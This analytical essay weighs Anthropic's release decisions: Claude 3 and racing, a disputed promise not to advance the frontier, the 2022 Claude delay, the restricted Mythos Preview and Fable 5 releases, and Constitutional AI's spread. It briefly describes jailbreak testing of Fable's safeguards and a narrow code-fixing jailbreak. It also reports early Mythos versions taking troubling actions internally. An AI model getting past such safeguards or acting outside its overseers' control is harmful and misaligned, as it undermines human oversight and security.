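Habryka's point that Opus was less far ahead than advertised eases the worry about leaks, since OpenAI had little to learn from a model no better than its own. But the release could still have pushed OpenAI to hurry, because customers will switch for a small advantage. Several users in these discussions said they were moving their subscriptions from ChatGPT to Claude, and one of them could easily imagine an email going round OpenAI telling everyone to move a bit faster before too many customers left.

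A commenter in *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* guessed that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months. The commenter added that the eventual effect on the arrival of human-level AI might be larger, because each release attracts more investment and persuades more people that AI is not like other technologies. This second effect matters more. Suppose OpenAI produces a new generation every 24 months. If Claude 3's only effect is to make one generation arrive three months early, all the later ones also arrive three months early. If it leads OpenAI and its investors to adopt a 21-month cycle, the fourth generation arrives a year early. The commenter gave a mechanism but no evidence for the three-month estimate, and Riggs thought the release was unlikely to change OpenAI's dates at all.

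### Whether a close rival drains money from the leader

*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post by bhauth, defends the release by arguing that competition would reduce investment in AI. Investors will invest heavily in a company with a monopoly on the best version of a world-changing technology, because it can charge what it likes. If several companies have equally good products, nobody knows which will win, and competition will hold down the winner's profits. Instead of giving OpenAI X billion dollars, bhauth suggests, investors might give OpenAI and Anthropic X/3 billion each. Together the two companies would then raise a third less than OpenAI would have raised alone, and OpenAI would have only a third as much to spend on its next model.

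In this defense, being close to the frontier is the benefit of the release, while everyone else saw it as the drawback. bhauth says that someone who worries about the social effects of chatbots should dislike having more good ones, but someone who worries about superintelligence should welcome anything that reduces the leading lab's funding.

One problem with this argument is that Google had already released Gemini Ultra, which was in roughly the same class as GPT-4, so OpenAI would not have had a monopoly even if Anthropic had not released Opus. The release added one more rival. It might also have attracted investment instead of dividing it, by showing that a company founded in 2021 could catch up with OpenAI in three years. In the discussion of Anthropic's announcement, one participant doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money, but nobody gave figures either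 way.

Having more labs at the frontier also makes it harder for them to agree to stop. bhauth replied that the labs were not going to agree anyway and that any pause would have to come from governments. That view was reasonable in 2024, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's 2026 campaign for its rivals to join a system of arms control.

Even if bhauth was right about money, the commenter who predicted a three-month acceleration could also be right, because OpenAI might have had less to spend but felt more pressure to spend it quickly.

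### What the poll measured

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, reported "lots of disagreement" with the poll entry "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk." Stein-Perlman had written in a comment that the release was fine and that most AI safety people were confused about the effects of such releases. Because so many users agreed, Stein-Perlman added a note wondering whether everyone had thought so all along.

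The voters were visitors to the thread who chose to vote, so the result shows only which way opinion leaned among people who follow Anthropic closely. It is still informative, because these people were quick to worry about AI and had more reason than most to be alarmed. If they did not think Claude 3 had made AI more dangerous, the case that it had cannot have been obvious.

Soon afterwards, someone cited the poll as evidence that most LessWrong users considered the release reasonable. Habryka objected that he had not read the question that way. He thought the release was pretty unreasonable because, in his view, Anthropic had broken a commitment about what it would release. He called this one of the most central things to judge the company on, and said he would be sad to see people treat the poll as approval of the decision. The other user apologized and corrected the comment.

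Habryka was right about the poll, whatever one thinks of the commitment. The poll question was about harm, and a person can break a promise without doing any harm, for example by borrowing a friend's car after promising not to and returning it undamaged with a full tank.

### The alleged promise

The commitment in question was that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier" of AI capabilities with a product launch. Nobody has published a document in which Anthropic promises this, and the evidence for it is people's memories of private conversations.

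The most important witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to Stein-Perlman's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer known as Gwern described getting a similar impression from a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell only the second best, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up. The first two versions of Claude were consistent with this policy. A critic of the company later reported that another early investor, Nishad Singh of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same belief as Moskovitz.

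Anthropic's staff remembered things differently. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, said that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before he joined and had never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He had heard something vaguer, something like thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. He attributed the conflicting accounts to honest miscommunication and to messages changing as people passed them on. Habryka had talked to more people about it and offered to bet against that explanation. Other employees told a critic that staying behind the frontier might have been the company's priority in practice for a while, but had never been a policy or a commitment.

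Much depends on the word "meaningfully". One poll entry was the claim that Anthropic's staff had told many prospective employees, collaborators and funders that the company would not advance the frontier with a product launch. After a user pointed out that the entry had left out "meaningfully", its author added it, and another user promptly switched from no to yes.

Critics also pointed to a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One critic thought that if Amodei had told investors this while telling Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could keep the best model in reserve and sell a slightly worse one, and new competitors would still stay away because they would know what it could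 release if they tried to compete. This explanation removes the contradiction, but few investors would probably have understood the pitch that way.

Nobody has established what words Amodei used, whether he was describing a plan or making a promise, or whether his conversation with Moskovitz came before the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. That policy has no rule about how Anthropic's models may rank against its rivals' models. Some readers concluded that it had replaced the earlier understanding, while others read it as an addition and went on assuming that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier. Even if Amodei did make the promise, it is unclear that Opus broke it, because a model that scores below GPT-4 Turbo on most tests has not clearly advanced the frontier.

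Dario Amodei had described a standard that avoids most of these difficulties. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he said that a company should give its investors, its employees and the outside world correct expectations and then deliver on them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". Claude 3 surprised many people, including Gwern, who had sometimes shared ideas with Anthropic and said after the release that this would probably stop for a while.

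Changing the plan would not have been wrong in itself. ChatGPT appeared a month after Gwern's conversation with Amodei and transformed the market, and a policy of selling the second-best model may have stopped making sense. But people had given money, advice and years of work partly because of what they understood the plan to be. They were entitled to hear that it had changed, and Anthropic could have told them in a paragraph. In June 2024, three months after the release, Stein-Perlman was still complaining that Anthropic had not clarified its commitments. Another user reported asking the company directly around the same time, and it apparently answered that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

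### Honesty and the rights of bystanders

One critic said that Anthropic's announcement was misleading whether or not Opus outperformed its peers. If it did not, the company had made a false claim about its product, and if it did, the company had misled everyone who expected it not to push the frontier. Opus could also have been slightly ahead in a few respects. That would make it easier to argue that Anthropic kept its promise, since a slight advance may not be a meaningful one, but "leading the frontier of general intelligence" would then be an exaggeration.

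A footnote to Anthropic's table mentioned that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. The footnote protects Anthropic from the charge of hiding those scores, but it also proves that the company knew about them. Few people read footnotes, and even Understanding AI, whose reviewer tested the model independently, described the published results as showing Opus narrowly beating GPT-4 Turbo.

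One LessWrong user was inclined to excuse this because every company exaggerates and marketing departments often say things that the technical staff do not believe. Habryka answered that nobody could hold an organization to account if its own public statements did not count as evidence. Habryka has the stronger argument. The exaggeration also matters because a rival's customers and investors react to how good they think a model is, so an inflated announcement increases the pressure on OpenAI without improving the product. Releasing the same three models with a more honest comparison would have intensified the race less and been better for Anthropic's reputation, and the company would have given up very little. Even someone who thinks Anthropic was right to sell Opus should therefore consider the way it announced the models a mistake.

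The objection that nobody consented to the risk is weaker against this release than against the company as a whole. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Opus could not cause mass deaths, so releasing it did not directly impose that risk on people who had never agreed to it. But it could treat some of them unfairly. When Anthropic asked the model to decide hypothetical cases, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, its answers shifted somewhat with the race, sex and age of the person described. The patient in such a case is not a customer and has no say in whether a hospital uses Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the results, but it would have been better still to build a model that declined to make decisions about kidney transplants.

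### What happened afterwards

The investment boom that followed counts against bhauth's reasoning, which assumed that investors would shy away from a market without a clear winner. By June 2026 Bloomberg was calling its program about the company *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and the record share sale followed in November. But bhauth claimed that a single dominant company would have attracted even more investment, and the amount raised in the actual world can't refute that.

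OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, ten weeks after Claude 3, and employees later told reporters that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. That month it also broke up its Superalignment team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Riggs had described both kinds of harm and thought them unlikely to follow from Claude 3. He may still have been right, because OpenAI had reasons unrelated to Claude 3. It launched GPT-4o the day before a large Google event, and one of the team's leaders said he had disagreed with management about the company's priorities for quite some time.

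The three-month estimate is even harder to check. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If Claude 3 brought it forward by three months, it would otherwise have come out in November. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that is true or whether GPT-5 would have come out in August anyway, and people inside OpenAI may not be able to either.

Anthropic clearly pushed the frontier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and its new models have routinely done so since. This suggests that no rule against pushing the frontier was in force by the middle of 2024. The releases are weak evidence of what Amodei told Moskovitz, though, because Amodei could have broken a sincere promise or dropped a plan he had never promised to keep. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025, he said that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well", but he was talking about the Responsible Scaling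 Policy and did not mention the frontier.

None of this can settle whether the managers chose well in March 2024. Their choice was better than waiting if

- E[V(release) | what they knew] > E[V(wait) | what they knew]

where V is again how well things go and E is the average over all the ways things might go, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose they reasonably saw a 20% chance that the release would bring OpenAI's next model forward by three months, and no chance of any other effect on its timing. The expected acceleration was then 0.6 months, and they could weigh that against the money and influence they stood to gain. If OpenAI did in fact hurry by three months, they were unlucky, and the 20% was no less reasonable. People find this hard to accept and tend to mark a choice down when it ends badly, as experiments on outcome bias have found.

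The most direct evidence about the decision would be in Anthropic's files from early 2024. They might show what its managers expected OpenAI to do, whether they considered a quieter launch, and whether anyone at the company asked what Amodei had told Moskovitz.

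## Holding back a finished model: Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

In 2022, about eighteen months before it released Claude 3, Anthropic finished a chatbot and decided to hold it back. In April 2026 it made a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers. Both decisions won the company admirers and were probably right, but a lab can be right to hold back a model even if it should never have built it.

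### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he kept it for internal safety testing because he feared a release would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and such a race began.

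Amodei gave the same explanation in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026. He said only Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were, and he called the situation a "one-time overhang". He presumably meant that the opportunity could not come twice, because once any company had released a good chatbot, everybody would know what was possible and holding back Claude would protect nothing. After ChatGPT came out, he said, Anthropic felt free to release its own model, but "probably the world gained a few months".

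Anthropic began a limited test of Claude in January 2023, as The Edge Malaysia reported, and launched it in March. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published shortly before the launch, explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Money may also have mattered. FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, had invested $500 million and went bankrupt in November 2022, so Anthropic needed something to show new investors. Google invested $300 million about a month after the test began. This suggests that Anthropic could not have waited much longer, though it doesn't count against the original decision to hold Claude back.

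Perrigo writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes it gave up the lead in consumer AI. Both are judging with hindsight, which makes a real sacrifice look larger than it was. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even OpenAI, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, his short summary of a *New York Times* column with that title. If OpenAI did not expect it, Amodei can hardly have known that he was giving up billions. He was giving up a chance of a hit, and even with one, a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve the tens of millions of users who came to ChatGPT.

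Hindsight can also make the decision look worse than it was. A critic could say the delay achieved nothing because a race began within months, but Amodei could not have known one was coming. When Perrigo asked him about the decision, he said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," and added that it was not totally clear-cut.

### Why OpenAI hurried

*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), the column that Willison summarized, is the earliest detailed account of how ChatGPT came about. It reports that in mid-November 2022, OpenAI's employees unexpectedly received orders to release a chatbot fast, mainly because OpenAI did not want other companies to upstage it.

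Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* traces OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT to rumors inside the company that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. A June 2026 Reuters report, carried by Daily Sabah, gives the same account, citing four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Then Sam Altman heard the rumors about Anthropic and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four people remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

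The evidence that Anthropic set off the rush is fairly good. Reporters have told compatible versions of the story for more than three years, starting within weeks of the events. But they rely on unnamed sources, perhaps some of the same ones each time, and employees do not always know their chief executive's reasons. Altman may have had more than one. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an excerpt from an article marking the launch's third anniversary, he hoped both to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

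OpenAI also had the means to build a chatbot without Anthropic's help. Some of its employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. The rumors therefore probably affected only the timing of OpenAI's chatbot launch.

If the reporting is right, there are three dates to compare:

| What Anthropic does | When the public gets a chatbot like ChatGPT |
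|---|---|
| Releases Claude as soon as it is ready | around August 2022 |
| Trains Claude and holds it back (what happened) | November 30, 2022 |
| Does not exist | perhaps March 2023 |

Going by these dates, holding back Claude delayed the chatbot race by about three months, and Anthropic's existence brought it forward by about three and a half months. The first two rows are a reason to praise the decision, and the last two are a reason to regret the company's effect on the race.

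The March date is the least certain. OpenAI had only considered it, and a rumor about Google might have had the same effect as the one about Anthropic. A chatbot that arrived together with the much stronger GPT-4 might also have caused an even bigger sensation. The last row assumes that Anthropic's founders left the industry. If they had stayed at OpenAI, we can't tell what the date would have been.

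This story complicates the case for treating the delay as a model of good behavior. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper on how AI companies can use costly actions to show that they take safety seriously. The paper praised Anthropic for delaying Claude and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have spurred. The delay may well have been sincere and costly, as the paper argued. But OpenAI appears to have rushed out ChatGPT because it had heard about Claude and didn't know, or didn't believe, that Anthropic was holding Claude back.

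Amodei compares his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both do better if both stayed silent, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The comparison fits only if OpenAI would have launched early even if it had been sure that Anthropic would wait. If Altman hurried because he feared Anthropic would launch first, as most accounts say, both companies might have waited had each trusted the other to. In that case, Anthropic could have tried to ease his fear by telling OpenAI that it had a chatbot and did not intend to be the first to release one. Altman might not have believed this, since the two companies' leaders were on bad terms, and the news might have made him hurry more.

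### Five things a lab can do with a new model

In March 2023 Anthropic posted its statement of views on LessWrong, and readers argued about how much credit the company deserved for delaying Claude's release. One thought it deserved a fair amount, because releasing Claude before ChatGPT could have brought it a lot of investment and publicity. Another doubted that the delay had done much to prevent racing, since people at OpenAI had learned what Claude could do. This commenter's best guess, with only about 30% confidence, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a Claude demonstration. Later reporting supports the idea that news of Claude reached OpenAI and mattered, though OpenAI's own projects were already under way.

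In reply, a commenter argued that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic while Anthropic was still showing restraint. To keep the possibilities apart, the commenter ranked five of them by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most:

1. building nothing
2. building a model and keeping it completely secret
3. building a model that competitors learn about
4. building a model and publicizing it with demonstrations
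5. building a model, publicizing it and releasing it to customers

Anthropic seems to have aimed for complete or nearly complete secrecy, but its competitors knew about the model. The commenter added that OpenAI was the one that released ChatGPT, so OpenAI should take the blame for the excitement that followed. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the pressure still belongs in a tally of Anthropic's effects, because a company can cause something without being at fault for it.

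Another user welcomed the ranking and wanted companies to get credit for acting well against their own incentives. But the user warned that an act can be very bad even when several alternatives are worse, and that the ranking might encourage people to excuse an act they would otherwise condemn merely because it was not the worst or second-worst option. The user had no firm view on whether Anthropic's policy was such an act.

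How a decision looks depends heavily on which options it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five possibilities speed up AI by 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 months. A model that competitors learn about then speeds up AI by four months less than a full release would, but by three months more than building nothing. Defenders of Anthropic tend to cite the first comparison and critics the second.

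The right comparison depends on the date of the decision. Claude already existed by the summer of 2022, so Amodei could no longer choose to build nothing, and a verdict on his decision to hold it back should leave that option out. Anthropic did have that option when it started training Claude. The decision to train deserves its own verdict, because if people discuss only the release, nobody has to justify the training.

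Complete secrecy should not be on the list either, because a company can take precautions against leaks but can't guarantee that they will work. Employees talk, so Anthropic should have expected word to get out. In the invented example, if the chance of a leak is 80%, holding back the model would speed up AI by an expected 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 months, which is much closer to the 3 months for a leaked model than the 1 month for a secret one.

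How much harm a leak does depends on what competitors need to know. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that there is often an obvious way to do a task, and others can copy it once they hear that somebody has succeeded. In other cases success depends on a clever trick, and a rumor only prompts people to look for it. A chatbot was easy to copy, at least for OpenAI, which had the underlying models and needed a reason to hurry.

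One commenter defended Anthropic by a different standard, the behavior of other startups. Startups normally rush whatever they build to market, the commenter argued, so one that holds back deserves notice. This restraint is a good reason to praise Anthropic and some evidence of how it might behave next time. But the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic chose its best option, since most startups aren't building something their founders consider a danger to humanity.

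### Mythos Preview

The ranking does not include giving a model to a few chosen users, which is what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers do not know about, in every major operating system and web browser, usually without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

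Anthropic reasoned that the same skill helps people who repair software and people who attack it. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could exploit flaws before anyone had fixed them. The company therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

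Anthropic's own rules did not require it to restrict Mythos. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical document on the model, explains that the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic deserves more credit for restricting the model voluntarily, but it also meant that no rule set out when the restriction could end.

The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by holding the model back. That may be too high, because Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. When Anthropic did release a model of this class in June, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity.

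### How dangerous the model was

Outside experts were divided. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the world was lucky that a public-spirited company had such a model. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that it was probably not as bad as people were saying, and pointed readers to the doubts of Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity.

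Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, calling the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". Many of his colleagues thought the model was about what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. He also pointed out that organizations rarely lose business by predicting calamity.

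The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access to Mythos Preview. The model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No AI model could complete any of them before April 2025. But Martin compared the model's success to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, and the institute acknowledged that the model had faced very weak defenses, without many of the protections real organizations use.

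These doubts weaken the case for the restriction but don't overturn it. If Swire and Martin were right, a general release in April would have done less harm than Anthropic feared. But Anthropic could not be sure of that in April, and it could still release the model later. Switching the model off after a release would not take back the flaws that attackers had already found with it. When experts disagree about a danger and waiting is reversible, it is reasonable to give up a few months of sales to find out who is right.

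### From restriction to release

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

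The first such model to reach the general public came from Anthropic. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The two announcements were nine weeks apart.

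On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed for a general release. A week later, it said they were robust enough. The two statements can be reconciled, because Anthropic had said it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it launched Fable with strong but imprecise ones. A separate AI system detects requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, many of them harmless, and passes them to an older, weaker model. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of tasks, although the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Still, few readers of the June 2 announcement probably expected a public release so soon.

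On June 12 the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had apparently learned of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find the few simple flaws found with the jailbreak, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.5 could match everything Mythos Preview could do.

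The government relaxed the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access worldwide (Fortune, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Since the government's letter gave no details of its concern, outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's word that the jailbreak was minor. The episode concerns the decision to release Fable in June, and someone who thinks that decision was hasty can still approve of the caution in April.

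### Judging the restriction

Anthropic could instead have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, kept it to itself, or given it to the same defenders without a public announcement. Keeping it would have left thousands of serious flaws in place until a less careful company built something similar. A quiet program would have drawn less attention from rivals, but the publicity also put people on guard. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said AI risk testing had intensified. The program probably would not have stayed secret anyway, with more than 50 organizations involved.

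The 10,000 flaws are weaker evidence for the restriction than they seem, because the same companies could have used the model to find them under a general release. Finding the flaws was a benefit of building the model and giving it to defenders. The restriction gave those defenders time to act before attackers could use the same model to look for flaws.

How useful that time was depends on how fast people fix software flaws. In April, 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and by June Anthropic said the main bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching flaws. Suppose software makers can fix 500 of the 10,000 flaws a week. They would fix 4,500 in nine weeks and all of them in 20, so a longer head start would be more useful, up to 20 weeks. Whether Fable's release ended the head start after nine weeks depends on whether attackers could reliably get around the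 safeguards meant to keep them from using the model for hacking.

The restriction also favored some people over others. Most of the launch partners were big American companies, and several of them compete with smaller firms that had no access. A hospital that used obscure software had to hope that its supplier was on the list. Anthropic had good reason to start with software that huge numbers of people rely on, and it broadened the list in June, but a private company was still deciding whose systems to protect first. Anthropic partly acknowledged this problem when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work.

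### Judging the decision to train it

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so the company could not easily have built a model with that general skill that was bad at hacking. It could have trained a smaller model, waited, or stopped. The case for going ahead is that somebody else would soon have built a similar model, and it was better for defenders to have one first. This is the argument for founding Anthropic applied to a single model, and it is also weakened by the company's effect on its rivals. By announcing a leap in ability, Anthropic showed them what was possible and gave their investors a reason to pay for it.

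That might still have been a good trade. Suppose that without Mythos Preview, a careless company would have released a similar model in April 2027 with no warning, but Anthropic's announcement made it hurry and release in December 2026. The danger would arrive four months sooner, but defenders would have had eight months to prepare. Whether they would be better off depends on how well they used that time. The example also assumes that the announcement would make the company hurry, which may not be true.

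The restriction also did nothing about dangers inside Anthropic, where employees began using an early version of the model on February 24, six weeks before the public heard of it. Before that, the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first, to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. Mythos Preview passed, and Anthropic later called it the best-aligned model it had ever trained. But early versions took a few troubling actions during internal use, and the company found problems in its own safety processes.

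Anthropic also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model was not speeding up AI research enough to cross the threshold in its policy. People who mainly fear hackers have good reason to be glad that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. The decision does much less to address fears that AI will escape human control or help build its own successors, because the model could contribute to either while only Anthropic's employees were using it.

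## Publishing a training method

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 three days after releasing it, but no company can take back a published idea. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which explained how to train a chatbot to turn down harmful requests. The paper gave enough detail for other developers to copy the method, and several of Anthropic's rivals did.

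### How Constitutional AI works

The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Workers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. This takes tens of thousands of human judgments, and nobody can read them all and work out what values they reflect as a whole. Anthropic had also found that its workers tended to prefer evasive answers, so its chatbot learned to answer awkward questions with a stock refusal.

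Constitutional AI replaces human judgments about harm with an AI's judgments, based on a short list of written principles called the constitution. In the first stage, researchers ask a chatbot trained only to be helpful for help with something harmful, such as hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it usually complies. They then tell the same model to criticize its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite the answer to remove the problem. They repeat this four times, drawing a principle each time, and train a new model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary questions.

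In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks one according to a principle from the constitution. One principle is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these AI judgments about harmlessness with 135,296 human judgments about helpfulness and trained a preference model on the mixture. The rest of the process is the same as RLHF.

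Some parts of the method mattered little. Adding more principles did not improve the scores for harmlessness. The criticisms were often wrong or exaggerated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without criticizing it first.

In the main comparison, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and chose the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models and almost never evasive.

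Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the test favored the new method. They told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older models were trained on human feedback collected before workers had this instruction. The result is good evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback about harm, but weaker evidence that it is better.

### The options for publishing

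Anthropic could have published the method in full, published it later, shared it only with safety researchers, or kept it private. Judging the decision requires comparing how each option would have affected the safety of other companies' models, the speed of AI development, and the public's ability to check what Anthropic was doing.

Full publication gave every developer a cheaper way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. It also helped developers with bad aims, because the method works with whatever principles they write down. Bai and colleagues warned that the method would make "pernicious systems" easier to train, and that developers who needed less human feedback might release models that people had barely observed. Anthropic knew about these dangers when it published, so they count in judging the decision even if they led to little harm.

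Publishing later would have given Anthropic a longer head start and time to watch for problems in its own models first. A short delay would probably have done little harm. Of the large developers discussed below, Google was the first to report using a version of the method, a year after publication.

Sharing the method only with safety researchers would have meant giving it to Anthropic's main rivals, because in 2022 many of the researchers best able to use it worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. University researchers, who need to publish their work, would have had to keep quiet about it. The method would also have been hard to keep secret, since its central idea can be stated in one sentence.

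Keeping the method private would have preserved a modest commercial advantage for Anthropic. It would also have left outsiders knowing less about how the company trained its models, though Anthropic could still have published its principles without the method. For a while it did nearly the opposite, leaving the method public for rivals to copy while Claude's users could not read the principles then in force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the only public version of Claude's constitution in July 2025 dated from May 2023, and nobody outside the company knew what the current versions contained.

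Full publication was probably the best of these options. The method was simple, much of it resembled work others had already published, and the safety benefits depended on other companies using it. But the case for full publication is weaker if the method also made AI considerably more useful and so sped up development.

### Who used it

Other developers' technical reports show that the method spread widely, though each company changed it. In *Gemini* (2023), Google described a recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Google used versions of its content policies as constitutions, and had a language model revise answers to harmful prompts and choose among several candidates. The constitutions varied by type of harm. In the one for elections, for example, Google told the model not to take sides. Google also kept using human feedback about harmful prompts.

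Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a set of guidelines on "safety and values", with principles to follow and others to avoid. The company had models write some answers that obeyed the guidelines and some that broke them, and used both as training data. In China, the government has a say in what those values are. A developer can use the same method to train a model not to help with weapons or not to criticize the authorities.

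DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, applied the idea to questions whose answers a computer can't check. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it had the model judge answers by voting and used the results as a reward in training. It reported that this significantly improved the model in "subjective evaluations". DeepSeek presented this as an improvement to its product, without particular emphasis on safety.

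The method has also reached public institutions. Universities and public researchers in Switzerland built Apertus, an open model. Its recommended instructions, reproduced in *Apertus* (2025), summarize a charter with articles on democratic principles and conflicts between values. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that Apertus's developers aligned the model using principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that countries such as Denmark should write constitutions for their own models with citizens' help and record minority views in the text. Otherwise, they argue, those countries will end up with values chosen by the big AI companies.

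None of this shows how much safer the method made anyone's models. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that even Anthropic combined it with human feedback and training in selected character traits, so the method's separate effect is unclear.

### What has changed since 2022

Beltoft and colleagues say Constitutional AI is widely considered one of the state-of-the-art ways to give models values, but by 2026 developers had changed much of the original method. According to *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the 16 short principles have grown into a document of 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words).

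Many newer systems score answers against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, instead of asking which of two answers better fits one principle. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes how researchers had Claude turn its own constitution into such a list. They score overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately, and a developer can increase the weight of either without retraining the judge from scratch. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, covers systems that write a new checklist for each instruction or revise their criteria during training.

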